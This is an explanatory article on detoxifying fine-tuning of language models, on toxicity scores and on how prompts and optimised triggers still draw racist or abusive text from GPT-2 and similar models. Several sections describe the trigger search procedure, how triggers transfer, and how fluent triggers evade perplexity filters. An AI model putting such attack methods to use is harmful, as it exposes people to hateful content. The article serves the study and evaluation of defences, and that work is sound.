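# Toxic output under adversarial prompts from language models fine-tuned to be non-toxic

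## Detoxifying fine-tuning and the scores used to judge it

Detoxification means changing a language model, or the way it runs, so that it writes less insulting, hateful or abusive text. A language model, such as the one behind a chatbot or autocomplete tool, is a neural network that gives a probability to every possible next word in a text. Developers train these models on very large collections of web pages, some of which contain abuse, and the models reproduce it. One early remedy was to train the finished model further on text chosen for being inoffensive. This reduced toxic output, but researchers kept finding prompts that still produced it, so it is unclear whether the extra training removes the abuse from a model or only makes it rarer.

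### How a model comes to write an insult

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, $x_{<t}$, the network computes a number $z_t[v]$, the logit, for each token $v$ in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that sum to one:

$$P(v \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{e^{z_t[v]}}{\sum_u e^{z_t[u]}}$$

The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. The user's text is the prompt, and the text the model adds is the continuation. Because the draw is random, one prompt can lead to many different continuations, some toxic and some not, so researchers measure how often the continuations are toxic. They usually exclude the least likely tokens before drawing. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) used nucleus sampling at 0.9, which keeps only the most probable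 tokens that together hold 90% of the probability.

Ordinary training adjusts the weights $\theta$ of the network to minimise the next-word loss over a corpus of $T$ tokens:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The loss is computed the same way for all text, so if the training pages often follow a group's name with an insult, training adjusts the weights to make that insult more probable after the name.

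*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) used Perspective, a Google classifier, to measure how much toxic text two training corpora contained. Perspective's toxicity score, from 0 to 1, estimates the probability that readers would judge a text rude or disrespectful. It has known biases, such as inflated scores for text that mentions minority identities. In the training data of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, 4.3% of documents scored 0.5 or more, compared with 2.1% in OpenWebText, an open replica of that data. OpenAI had already used a blocklist of offensive Reddit forums when it gathered the links for its data.

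The size of the network seems to matter much less than the data. *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2022) compared five models with 126 million to 530 billion weights, trained on the same corpus, and found nearly identical toxicity on a shared set of prompts. Without a prompt, between 1.5% and 3.9% of each model's documents were toxic, though the largest model had the highest rate.

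### Training on clean text

The method behind the best-known form of detoxifying fine-tuning had nothing to do with toxicity at first. Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Stop Pretraining*, took a finished model and gave it a second phase of ordinary training on text from one field, such as biomedical papers or news, after which it did better on classification tasks in that field. They named this domain-adaptive pretraining, or DAPT. Gehman and colleagues treated inoffensive web text as one more field:

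1. Score the documents of OpenWebText, about eight million of them, with Perspective.
2. Keep the least toxic 2%. This left 151,915 training documents, with an average score of 0.021 and a highest score of 0.032.
3. Resume GPT-2's next-word training on those documents for three passes, with the loss unchanged.

Wang and colleagues later took the training text from the model itself. They had it write 100,000 documents and trained it on the less toxic half, reasoning that a model's own output covers the kinds of text it will later produce.

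No toxic continuation appears anywhere in the training data of either procedure, and the loss has no term that penalises one. Toxic words lose probability only by displacement. For a training token $y$ in some context, with loss $\ell = -\log P(y)$, the slope of the loss with respect to the logit of any token $v$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z[v]} = P(v) - \mathbf{1}[v = y]$$

so each update raises the word that did occur and lowers every other word in proportion to the probability it already had. A swearword sinks together with thousands of harmless words that also failed to occur. Moreover, the push applies directly only in contexts that the clean documents contain. A corpus in which no document scores above 0.032 has very few insults in it, so the training almost never covers what should come after one. The model's behaviour there does change, because the same weights serve all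 contexts, but it changes as a side effect.

*Detecting and Exorcising Statistical Demons from Language Models* (2020) gives some support for this worry. Recurrent networks (an older design) trained only on acceptable text also came to fit unacceptable text better as the networks got larger and had more acceptable text to train on. The parallel with a fine-tuned GPT-2 is loose, because the unwanted signal in that study consisted of three-word sequences and the networks were trained from scratch.

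Text labeled "non-toxic" is not always clean enough to detoxify a model. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on comments that human annotators had labeled non-toxic, and it became slightly more toxic. They suspect the cause was the comments' average toxicity score of 0.17, far above the 0.03 of their own filtered text. The comments' average was also above the 0.12 that the model averaged when generating text without a prompt.

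Other training methods do use the bad text. *The CRINGE Loss* (2022) penalises each token of a negative example by contrasting it with a token sampled from the model's own predictions. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025), a second model learns to produce the outputs that a toxicity classifier rates worst, and the main model learns to avoid them. In preference training, now common for chatbots, people or a classifier mark one of two replies as better, and training raises its probability relative to the other.

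Decoding-time methods change how a model chooses words during generation without changing its weights. A crude version sets the probability of every word on a blocklist to zero. Liu and colleagues instead trained two auxiliary models, one on non-toxic comments (logits $z^+$) and one on toxic comments (logits $z^-$), and sampled each token from $\text{softmax}(z + \alpha(z^+ - z^-))$, where $z$ is the original model's logits and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering.

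Their experiments give a rough idea of how much the toxic examples help. On 10,000 non-toxic prompts, with 25 continuations each, the large version of GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic continuation for 52% of prompts. The model fine-tuned only on non-toxic comments still did so for 46%, and a DAPT model for 36%. When they steered GPT-2 away from the toxic-comment model, without using a clean-text model, the figure dropped to 19%. The toxic comments therefore reduced toxicity more than the clean ones did, though the comparison is imperfect because the experimenter chooses the steering strength and the steered text was also less fluent.

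### Two scores and the number of tries

Take $N$ prompts, draw $k$ continuations of each, and let $s_{ij}$ be the toxicity score of the $j$-th continuation of prompt $i$. Gehman and colleagues introduced the two measures that later work adopted:

$$\text{expected maximum toxicity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{1 \le j \le k} s_{ij}$$

$$\text{toxicity probability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_{1 \le j \le k} s_{ij} \ge 0.5\right]$$

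They set $k$ at 25 and stopped each continuation at 20 tokens. Both measures depend only on the most toxic continuation of each prompt. If $p_k(\tau)$ is the share of prompts whose most toxic continuation scores at least $\tau$, then toxicity probability is $p_k(0.5)$, and expected maximum toxicity is the integral of $p_k(\tau)$ from 0 to 1. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same identity for a measure of the same form, applied to models that are supposed to have forgotten particular facts.

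Suppose that every continuation has a 2% chance of being toxic, whatever the prompt. That is about the share of toxic documents that several of Wang and colleagues' models wrote unprompted. The chance of at least one toxic continuation in $k$ tries is then $1 - 0.98^k$ (arithmetic):

| Continuations per prompt | Chance of at least one toxic |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 25 | 40% |
| 100 | 87% |

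The model is the same in every row, so a toxicity probability means very little without its $k$. A defence that cuts the toxicity rate per try tenfold, to 0.2%, lowers the probability at 25 tries to 5%, but at 250 tries it is back to 39% (calculated).

Toxicity probability also depends on how risk is spread across prompts, and real prompts are not equally risky. If the 2% came from one prompt in ten with a 20% rate and nine that never produced toxic output, toxicity probability would be 9% at 10 tries and 10% at 25, so the extra tries would add little.

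The problem affects at least one published comparison. Gehman and colleagues tested PPLM, a decoding-time method that adjusts the network's internal state at each step using gradients from a toxicity classifier. PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation, against 0.2 for plain GPT-2, so they used a tenth of the prompts and drew 10 continuations for each instead of the 25 drawn for other methods. PPLM's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts was 0.17, lower than DAPT's 0.23. With 25 continuations, PPLM's probability would have been between 0.17 and 0.37 if the smaller set of prompts was typical (calculated here; the upper end assumes all prompts are equally risky). The published numbers therefore don't show which method was better on these prompts.

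Reisizadeh and colleagues give an estimator that would settle such cases without new samples. If $c$ of $n$ scores reach the threshold, the chance that a random subset of $k$ scores contains at least one of them is $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. By this formula, a prompt with one toxic continuation among 25 would count as 0.4 at $k = 10$.

Testing only the single most probable continuation, known as greedy decoding, errs the other way, because it can miss information that the model reveals under sampling. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024), a model appeared to have forgotten its target facts under greedy decoding, but for 38% of the questions the upper bound on expected leakage under sampling was above 10%. The true leakage may be smaller. Reisizadeh and colleagues asked three models, each put through a different forgetting procedure,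 for a new bus route number from a news benchmark story they should have forgotten. The greedy answers were irrelevant, but all three models gave the right number in the worst of 64 samples.

A model retrained without the story did the same. Taking the maximum over many tries also picks up lucky hits and, for toxicity, the classifier's false alarms, so a high score at a large $k$ is weaker evidence of leftover training than it looks.

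### What makes a prompt hard

The choice of prompts matters as much as the number of tries. Experimenters get hard prompts by selecting difficult natural ones, searching for strings by optimisation, or writing a context in which abusive text is expected.

Gehman and colleagues split 100,000 web sentences in half and used the opening halves as prompts. They count a prompt as toxic if it scores 0.5 or more for toxicity. Their "challenging subset" is the 1,225 prompts for which each of the five models in their study, none of them detoxified, produced at least one continuation scoring 0.9 or more. Many of these prompts are toxic themselves, while others are innocuous but end on an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of". People wrote all of them for ordinary reasons, and Gehman and colleagues did not use any detoxified model to select them.

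A universal adversarial trigger is a short string, found by optimisation, that pushes a model towards a chosen kind of output whatever text surrounds it. Gehman and colleagues describe the earlier triggers against GPT-2 as nonsensical. Testing a fine-tuned model with a trigger optimised on the original model shows whether fine-tuning has disrupted an existing weakness. An adaptive attack is a much harsher test, running the search on the defended model itself to find out whether it has a new weakness.

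Context-setting prompts use a readable instruction, persona or stretch of dialogue to make toxic text a natural continuation. Even mild wording has an effect. Wang and colleagues were trying to get clean text from their 1.3-billion-parameter model, which wrote toxic documents 2.2% of the time with no prompt. An opening line promising kind and respectful language raised this to 5.5%, and a line promising that no rude language would follow raised it to 6.6%. They attributed this to the model following the topic of the prompt. Openings taken from the model's own least toxic documents lowered the rate to 0.44%. If tries are independent, the chance of at least one toxic document in 25 tries would be 82% at the 6.6% rate and 10% at the 0.44% rate. These rates come from a single model.

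### Suppression and removal

Suppression makes toxic output less likely on ordinary inputs. Removal leaves the model unable to produce it on any input.

Research on machine unlearning, the attempt to delete things from trained models, mostly uses "removal" more narrowly, for the influence of particular training data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to keep the word "unlearning" for cases where the treated model $\Theta'$ is nearly indistinguishable from a model $\Theta_R$ retrained without a specified set of documents:

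$$\text{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'), \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the distribution of models that the random training process could yield and $\tau$ is a tolerance. Detoxifying fine-tuning does not try to meet this condition. The toxic documents already influenced the model during pretraining, and fine-tuning only trains it on more text. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) classify this kind of additional training as output suppression, which makes unwanted content less likely but does not guarantee that the model won't produce it.

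Deleting the data would not guarantee clean output either. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model retrained without a certain phone number may still generate it, because its training data includes other phone numbers. The problem is worse for toxicity. Wang and colleagues give the example of a sentence claiming that poor people don't deserve nice houses, which contains no word that belongs on a blocklist. A model that can write about housing in English can also write that sentence. Strict removal is therefore probably impossible for any useful model, and a single toxic output would refute a claim of it. The practical questions are how rare toxic output becomes, on which prompts, and how much effort an adversary needs to elicit it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods for language models, likewise treats suppression as the pragmatic choice, since true removal often means modifying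 all of a model's weights and is hard to guarantee even then.

A behavioural test, which judges a model only by its outputs on chosen inputs, can therefore show that the model still produces toxic text, but it cannot confirm that fine-tuning removed the ability to do so. If 25 continuations of a prompt are all clean, the toxic rate on that prompt could still be as high as 11% at 95% confidence (own calculation), and the result doesn't cover untested prompts. Nucleus sampling can also hide toxic output. If the test samples only from the top 90% of the probability and fine-tuning pushes a slur just outside that range, the slur won't appear in the test, but a user with a looser sampling setting can still get it.

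There is less evidence from inside the network. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) examines 12 unlearning methods for image classifiers. For most of them, steering the network's internal features at run time restored much of the supposedly deleted information, which the output tests had missed. Toxicity is much less clearly defined than a class of images, so this way of testing probably carries over to language models better than the result.

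## 2019: optimised strings that made GPT-2 write racist text

*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) introduced universal adversarial triggers, strings that work on any input. Most earlier attacks on language software altered one particular input. A universal string is a bigger problem for developers because an attacker needs the model's weights only to find it, and then anyone can paste it in front of any text.

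The simplest example involves a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. Putting the words "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive reviews cut its accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. An automatic search found those words.

### How the search works

GPT-2 is a harder target than a classifier. A good language model continues whatever the user wrote, so no string can force one exact sentence after every input. Wallace and colleagues therefore settled for similar content. They took a set $\mathcal{Y}$ of racist target texts and a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of ordinary user inputs, and searched for the trigger $a$ that minimises

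$$L(a) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mathcal{Y},\, q \sim \mathcal{Q}} \sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \log\big(1 - p(y_i \mid a, q, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})\big)$$

The search minimised a loss that falls as the model gives more probability to each word of the racist texts. At first the researchers used racist tweets as the target texts and non-racist tweets as the user inputs. Replacing the racist tweets with thirty handwritten racist statements worked about as well, even without user inputs in the search.

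The slope of each term with respect to the target word's logit is $-p$ (own calculation), compared with $-(1-p)$ in ordinary next-word training. The search therefore gives the most weight to racist words that the current trigger already makes likely, and very little to improbable ones. This suits the relaxed goal, since any racist output will do.

Finding the best string is a problem of size. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, which allows roughly $10^{28}$ strings of six tokens (arithmetic). Wallace and colleagues adapted HotFlip, an earlier method that uses gradients to guess which replacements are worth trying:

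1. Start with the letter "a" six times.
2. Run the model and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each trigger token's embedding $e_i$, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the network.
3. For one position, estimate how much each token in the vocabulary would change the loss if it went there. The estimate is $(e' - e_i)^\top \nabla_{e_i} L$, where $e'$ is the embedding of the candidate.
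4. Keep the 100 most promising candidates, measure the true loss with each, and choose the best.
5. Move to the next position, and go through the string again until the loss stops improving.

One pass over six positions thus takes about 600 real measurements, whereas trying every token would take about 300,000. The procedure doesn't guarantee the best string, but Wallace and colleagues report that restarts from different starting points reached similar losses, which means that several effective triggers exist and the best one isn't needed.

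### What the trigger did

"Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP" ran the search on the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The resulting string consists of capitalised fragments and mild profanity, and ends with the name of a racial group. Of 100 continuations, sampled by choosing each token from the ten most probable and labeled by hand, 63% contained explicitly racist statements. The figure was 2% when the prompt was the group name alone, so most of the effect came from the nonsense in front of the name. Replacing the name with those of other groups also produced abusive text.

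The published breakdown contains an error, because its percentages add up to 110%. Besides the 63%, it lists 20% that discuss race without explicit racism, 25% that are offensive but not racist, and 2% that are neither. The paper also gives a total of 98% for racial or offensive samples, which would fit if the 25% were really 15%. The researchers labeled the samples themselves and acknowledge that such judgments are highly subjective.

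The string also worked on the 345-million-parameter GPT-2, although the search had not used that model. Of 100 samples, 58% were explicitly racist, and the text was more fluent than the small model's. With 100 samples per model, the 95% intervals are about 53–72% for the small model and 48–67% for the larger one (own calculation), so the data don't show that the string was weaker on the larger model. Wallace and colleagues report no results for the two largest versions of GPT-2. A later group found that the string also made Meta's OPT-350M produce racist text, but gave no rate.

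The evidence that the trigger is "universal" for GPT-2 is weaker than these percentages suggest, because all the labeled samples came from the trigger alone, with no user text after it. The paper includes a few examples in which harmless user text follows the trigger and GPT-2 still produces abusive text, but it doesn't report how often this happens.

### PPLM against ten triggers

Apparently the first defence that anyone tried on these strings was PPLM, the decoding-time method that Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, built on the 345-million-parameter GPT-2. As GPT-2 reads a text it stores internal values $H$ for every earlier token, and it consults them when it predicts the next one. PPLM adds a small classifier, a single layer trained on a public set of comments with toxicity labels, which estimates from the network's internal values whether the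 text is turning toxic. Before each new token, PPLM shifts the stored values away from toxicity:

$$\Delta H \leftarrow \Delta H - \alpha\, \frac{\nabla_{\Delta H} \log p(\text{toxic} \mid H + \Delta H)}{\lVert \nabla_{\Delta H} \log p(\text{toxic} \mid H + \Delta H) \rVert}$$

For detoxification, PPLM takes ten such steps per token, with $\alpha = 0.02$. These steps alone would soon produce gibberish that scores well on the classifier. PPLM therefore penalises predictions that drift far from GPT-2's own, and it samples each token in proportion to its shifted probability raised to the power 0.9 times its original probability raised to the power 0.1.

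Dathathri and colleagues used the code that Wallace's group had released to produce ten triggers, including the published string. They generated 50 continuations for each trigger and for each of three group names on their own, both with and without PPLM. Four volunteers marked texts as toxic or not.

| Prompt | Samples | Toxic, plain GPT-2 | Toxic, with PPLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name for Asian people | 50 | 10% | 6% |
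| Name for Jewish people | 50 | 12% | 4% |
| Name for Black people | 50 | 8% | 10% |
| Ten triggers together | 500 | 63.6% | 4.6% |
| Published trigger alone | 50 | 82% | 4% |

The drop on the triggers is far too large to be chance. None of the changes on the bare names is statistically significant, and one is an increase. Pooled across the three names, the rate was 10% before PPLM and 6.7% after (calculated from the individual results). With PPLM, the optimised strings were no more likely to produce toxic text than a plain group name.

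The table also shows that the score depends heavily on what the labelers counted. On this size of GPT-2, the published trigger scored 58% when Wallace's group counted explicit racism and 82% when the volunteers counted toxicity of any kind. Adding the 21% of samples that Wallace's group labeled offensive but not racist raises the first figure to 79%, close to the volunteers' figure.

### Why this was a weak test

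The triggers were the best strings the search could find for GPT-2 without a defence. PPLM changes the function that the search had optimised. Write $L_M(a)$ for the attacker's loss on the original model and $L_D(a)$ for the loss on the defended one. A fixed attack finds $a^*$, the string that minimises $L_M$, and then tries it on the defended model. An adaptive attack minimises $L_D$ directly, and by definition

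$$\min_a L_D(a) \le L_D(a^*)$$

An ideal adaptive attacker therefore does at least as well as the fixed one on this loss, and may do far better. The 4.6% measures PPLM's performance against old strings, so it is only a rough lower bound on what a determined attacker could get. It is rough because real searches are imperfect and a lower loss doesn't translate exactly into a higher toxicity rate.

There is some direct evidence that triggers are fitted to the model they were tuned on. Wallace and colleagues also attacked models that answer questions about a passage, using strings that force a chosen answer. Their trigger for "who" questions succeeded 48.3% of the time on the model it was tuned on, but only 21.9% and 4.2% of the time on two models with different designs. Deleting tokens from a trigger always weakened it on the original model but sometimes strengthened it on another. For "why"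 questions, shortening the trigger raised its success rate on a model it was not tuned on from 49.7% to 72.9%. Wallace and colleagues describe the strings as overfitted to their original target.

However, the racist trigger moved fairly easily between undefended models, so fragility alone probably doesn't explain PPLM's result. PPLM's design may be another reason, because it updates the stored values for the whole text so far, including the trigger. If the trigger works because its tokens leave a particular pattern in the network's memory, it would work less well when PPLM rewrites that pattern ten times before each word. This is only a guess, which Dathathri and colleagues didn't test, but it would fit PPLM's much smaller effect on toxic prompts written by people. In one later comparison, PPLM lowered the average toxicity score on such prompts only from 49 to 46 out of 100.

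The ten triggers are also similar to one another. Eight contain the same dated and offensive word for Black people, and most look like variations on one pattern, so a defence against that pattern would block all eight. Since the search can find many other effective triggers, blocking these ten is weak evidence that a defence would block the rest.

Testing a model on fixed, published strings still shows how it responds to attackers who copy them, but not how it would respond to attackers who can run the search again. Running the search against PPLM would have taken a lot of compute, because the attacker would have to run or imitate ten inner updates for every token. *Leashing the Inner Demons* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2022) measured PPLM at 0.330 seconds per token, against 0.043 for plain GPT-2. A fine-tuned model presents hardly any such obstacle, because it has the same structure as the original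 with different weights, and the attacker could load the new weights and run the old code.

Xu and colleagues used the same ten strings as a benchmark for their own defence. They fine-tuned a second GPT-2 on toxic text generated by GPT-2, then re-ranked the ten most probable next tokens to favour those to which the second model gave low probability. They got 23 toxic continuations out of 500, the same as PPLM. The two counts are not directly comparable, because Xu and colleagues took PPLM's from the 2019 paper, where volunteers judged the text, and ran no human evaluation themselves. They also used a larger GPT-2. Neither group searched for a new trigger against its own defence.

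### Deleting, shuffling and swapping the words

Changing a string can also make it fail. In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) treated the published GPT-2 trigger as four words, removed them one at a time from the left, and generated ten sentences at each stage. Racist sentences became rarer with every deletion, though some remained until late, and the group name on its own didn't have the effect. Ten sentences per stage is too few to estimate useful rates.

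They then tried all 24 orders of the four words, and six produced coherent racist text. Five of those six put the group name last. Since only six of the 24 orders do so (3 × 2 × 1), the trigger worked in nearly every order that kept the group name last, but in only one of the other 18.

Changing the trigger's last word supports the same conclusion. Names of other ethnic and religious groups, and of nationalities, led to offensive text about those groups. When Subhash and colleagues tried 100 random English words in that position, only five gave problematic output. They warn that these results come from a single trigger, and they don't specify which model they used for the edits.

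The pattern suggests that the opening fragments make the text hostile and the final word supplies a target. Subhash and colleagues offer a similar, geometric explanation. They averaged GPT-2's final-layer representations of each sentence and projected the averages into fewer dimensions. The trigger landed close to racist sentences, including ones the search had never used, and far from positive or unrelated ones. On this view, GPT-2 processes the trigger much as it would a racist sentence. They acknowledge that such projections can mislead, and closeness doesn't prove that the location causes the output. If the explanation is right, blocking a particular string does little good, because any other text that lands in the same region, including ordinary readable text, should have the same effect.

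### Triggers against detoxified models

A brief search found no trigger from these years optimised against a model fine-tuned on non-toxic text, though one may exist. The nearest case found was *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers* (Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues, 2022), which ran the 2019 trigger search on DialoGPT, an ordinary chatbot, and tried to make the resulting triggers look natural.

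A filter can spot nonsense strings by their high perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. Ordinary DialoGPT conversations scored about 39, while the original style of trigger scored around ten million. Mehrabi and colleagues first added a term to the search that rewards probable wording, which lowered perplexity to about ten thousand. Their better method searched for a single trigger word and fed it to DialoGPT along with the conversation so far. It let the model write several complete remarks, then sent the most toxic one as the attack. These attacks scored about 160.

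They tested each attack on 100 conversations, half on neutral topics and half on subjects from Reddit. Human raters judged around 20% of the replies toxic, with little difference between the three attacks, so making the attacks fluent barely reduced their effectiveness. Remarks chosen for being mild worked worst, which suggests that much of the effect came from how provocative the remarks were.

The researchers' defence checks each reply with a toxicity classifier, works out which words in the user's message led to the toxic part, hides those words and generates the reply again, several times if necessary. It stopped every attack as judged by the same classifier, but this was almost guaranteed because the defence uses that classifier to decide when to regenerate a reply. One round removed 70% of the toxic replies to attacks that the researchers wrote by hand. They didn't optimise any new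 triggers with the defence running.

Optimised attacks on models that developers had trained to be safe appear in work from 2023 on. A lack of computing power can't explain why the experiment is missing before then. The first trigger search used a small model and limited hardware, and attacking a GPT-2 fine-tuned on clean text would have taken no more computing than attacking the original.

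## 2020: RealToxicityPrompts and the fine-tuned model that still turned toxic

Most people type ordinary sentences into a language model rather than nonsense strings, and Gehman and colleagues wanted to know how toxic a model becomes on those sentences, before and after training on clean text. They had autocomplete in mind, where software finishes a sentence the user has started. On the Allen Institute for AI's *Real Toxicity Prompts* page, which accompanies the data, they wrote that certain prompts still made their models toxic "despite our attempted interventions".

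### Building the prompts

The researchers split OpenWebText into sentences, dropped any shorter than 64 characters or longer than 1,024, and scored the rest for toxicity with Perspective. Toxic sentences are rare on the web, so a random sample would have contained few of them. To include more, the researchers divided the 0-to-1 scale into four equal bands and drew 25,000 sentences from each. After removing text that wasn't in English, they split each sentence into a prompt, about 12 words long on average, and its original ending, and scored the two separately.

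Half of the 100,000 sentences came from the two upper toxicity bands, but only 21,744 of the prompts score 0.5 or more for toxicity, and 77,272 score less. Most toxic sentences contain abuse in only one half.

This makes "non-toxic prompt" a slightly misleading name. About 50,000 of the full sentences were toxic, and at most 21,744 of those supplied a toxic prompt. By subtraction, and allowing for the thousand or so sentences lost in cleaning, at least 27,000 of the non-toxic prompts, more than a third, are openings of sentences that Perspective rated toxic as a whole. Autocomplete users would encounter such openings much less often, so the set is a poor guide to how often the public would see abuse, though it is good for comparing methods.

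### Clean training against the alternatives

Gehman and colleagues applied DAPT to the smallest GPT-2, the largest model their budget allowed. They kept the roughly 150,000 clean training documents separate from the documents that supplied the prompts. For comparison, they trained a second copy of the model the same way on the most toxic 2% of OpenWebText, whose documents had an average toxicity score of 0.59.

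They compared DAPT with four other treatments:

- Attribute markers. They put a marker meaning "toxic" or "non-toxic" in front of each document in a random sample of similar size and continued training. At test time they put the non-toxic marker in front of every prompt.
- Vocabulary shifting. With GPT-2's weights frozen, they learned how strongly each token goes with clean or toxic documents, and added that value, multiplied by three, to the token's logit.
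- A word filter, built from a public blocklist.
- PPLM, the decoding-time method that had done so well against the 2019 triggers.

The table gives toxicity probability over 25 continuations per prompt, or 10 for PPLM.

| Treatment | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-2) | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| DAPT on clean text | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Attribute markers | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
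| Vocabulary shifting | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Word filter | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| PPLM (10 tries) | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| DAPT on toxic text | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.96 |

DAPT on clean text reduced toxicity far more than the markers, the vocabulary shift or the blocklist. The blocklist did surprisingly little. Altered spellings can get past it. In one published sample, GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model, wrote a swearword with dollar signs in it, and the text still scored 0.62 for toxicity.

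All of these figures depend on Perspective. Three of the researchers judged 100 GPT-2 texts by hand and agreed with Perspective 80% of the time, compared with 88% for text written by people.

DAPT barely reduced GPT-2's general quality. Perplexity on held-out web text (lower is better) rose from 18.04 to 18.57 after training on clean text and to 18.53 after training on toxic text. The clean-trained model produced at least one toxic output in 25 unprompted tries 9% of the time, compared with 93% for the toxic-trained model, so a developer who watched only perplexity would miss the difference.

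### Does clean training help less on harder prompts?

DAPT cut toxicity probability by about 73% with no prompt, 52% on non-toxic prompts and 33% on toxic ones, so in relative terms the benefit of clean training fades as prompts get harder. This pattern depends on the scale used.

| Effect of DAPT on clean text (all arithmetic) | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative cut in toxicity probability | 73% | 52% | 33% |
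| Drop in percentage points | 24 | 25 | 29 |
| Relative cut in the toxic rate per try, if all prompts are equally risky | 76% | 60% | 57% |

The last row undoes the effect of taking 25 tries. It turns the earlier formula for repeated tries around, with $P$ as the toxicity probability and $q$ as the toxic rate per try:

$$q = 1 - (1-P)^{1/25}$$

On toxic prompts, this gives a rate per try of 8.1% before clean training and 3.5% after. The rate falls from 2.6% to 1.0% on non-toxic prompts, and from 1.6% to 0.4% with no prompt.

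Toxicity probability can't exceed 1, so when a model is very likely to produce toxic text at least once in 25 generations, a large cut in its underlying rate barely lowers the score. Most of the apparent gap between toxic and non-toxic prompts could come from this ceiling. The gap between having a prompt and having none looks more reliable.

These rates are rough because they assume that every continuation is equally likely to be toxic. That is reasonable without a prompt, since every continuation starts from the same place, but real prompts differ a lot and the error could go either way. The individual scores behind the averages would show the actual rates.

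Even after fine-tuning, 59% of toxic prompts drew toxic text from the model at least once in 25 tries. Gehman and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning on non-toxic text made the model less likely to produce toxic text spontaneously, but that a prompt could still bring it out.

### PPLM's apparent lead

In the first table PPLM beats clean training in every column, and the paper describes it as among the most effective methods tested on toxic prompts. But PPLM had fewer chances to produce toxic text, and the published figures don't establish which of the two methods is better on either toxic or non-toxic prompts.

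Let $q_i$ be the chance that one continuation of prompt $i$ is toxic under PPLM. The score of 0.49 means that on average a prompt had a 51% chance of producing 10 clean continuations. The function $x^{2.5}$ is convex, so the average over prompts for 25 tries obeys

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-q_i)^{25} \;\ge\; \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-q_i)^{10}\right)^{2.5} = 0.51^{2.5} \approx 0.19$$

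PPLM's toxicity probability at 25 tries can therefore be calculated to lie between 0.49 and about 0.81. It would be 0.49 if some prompts always produced toxic text within 10 tries and the rest never did, and about 0.81 if all toxic prompts were equally risky. DAPT's 0.59 is within that range, assuming that the 10,000 prompts used for PPLM are typical.

RealToxicityPrompts does not make clear how many tries it used for PPLM's unprompted score of 0.05. If it used 10, the score would be 0.12 at 25 tries (calculated here), which is worse than DAPT's 0.09. The conversion is almost certainly sound here, because without a prompt all tries share one starting point.

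The appendix lists two more differences. PPLM ran on the medium-sized GPT-2, while every other treatment used the small one. This probably matters little, because the untreated medium model scored 0.85 on toxic prompts and 0.47 on non-toxic ones, close to the small model's scores. PPLM also chose each token from the ten most probable, whereas the other methods used nucleus sampling. The researchers didn't run plain GPT-2 with top-ten sampling, so we don't know how much that setting contributed to PPLM's result.

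Liu and colleagues ran a fairer comparison a year later, giving PPLM and DAPT the same large GPT-2, the same nucleus sampling and the same number of continuations (25). On non-toxic prompts, PPLM's toxicity score was 0.518, almost the same as the untreated model's, while DAPT's was 0.36. PPLM did this poorly even though they had retrained its toxicity classifier for the larger model and searched for good settings, ending with steps ten times the size of those used in 2020.

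The comparison included no toxic prompts, and its settings were chosen using only twenty prompts. PPLM took 25 seconds per continuation, so it was tested on 1,000 prompts instead of 10,000. Still, the lead disappeared completely under equal conditions, so it was probably never very large, and DAPT looks stronger than PPLM on non-toxic prompts.

### The prompts that beat every model

Gehman and colleagues also looked for prompts that drew toxic text from every model. All five untreated models had produced a continuation scoring 0.9 or more on each of the 1,225 prompts in the challenging subset. Of these prompts, 327 also drew such a continuation from every detoxified model. That is about a quarter of the subset and a third of one percent of all prompts. On these 327, the model trained on clean text wrote continuations that scored far above the 0.5 threshold, which means Perspective rated them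 nearly certain to be called toxic by people.

It isn't clear that PPLM was tested on all 327 prompts. It ran on only a tenth of the full set, and if that tenth was chosen at random, it would contain only about 120 of the 1,225.

The innocuous prompts are more interesting than the toxic ones. One of the paper's examples breaks off after "called me", in a sentence about men swearing at the writer. Another stops after "someone being an", and a third after the word "full", where the writer is starting to doubt what a woman says. The usual way to finish each sentence is rude, so a model that predicts English well will give the rude word a high probability even if the prompt isn't hostile.

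The same prompts can also produce harmless continuations. GPT-2 continued the sentence about the doubtful woman with "of water" in one sample, which scored 0.02, and with the usual obscenity in another, which scored 0.93.

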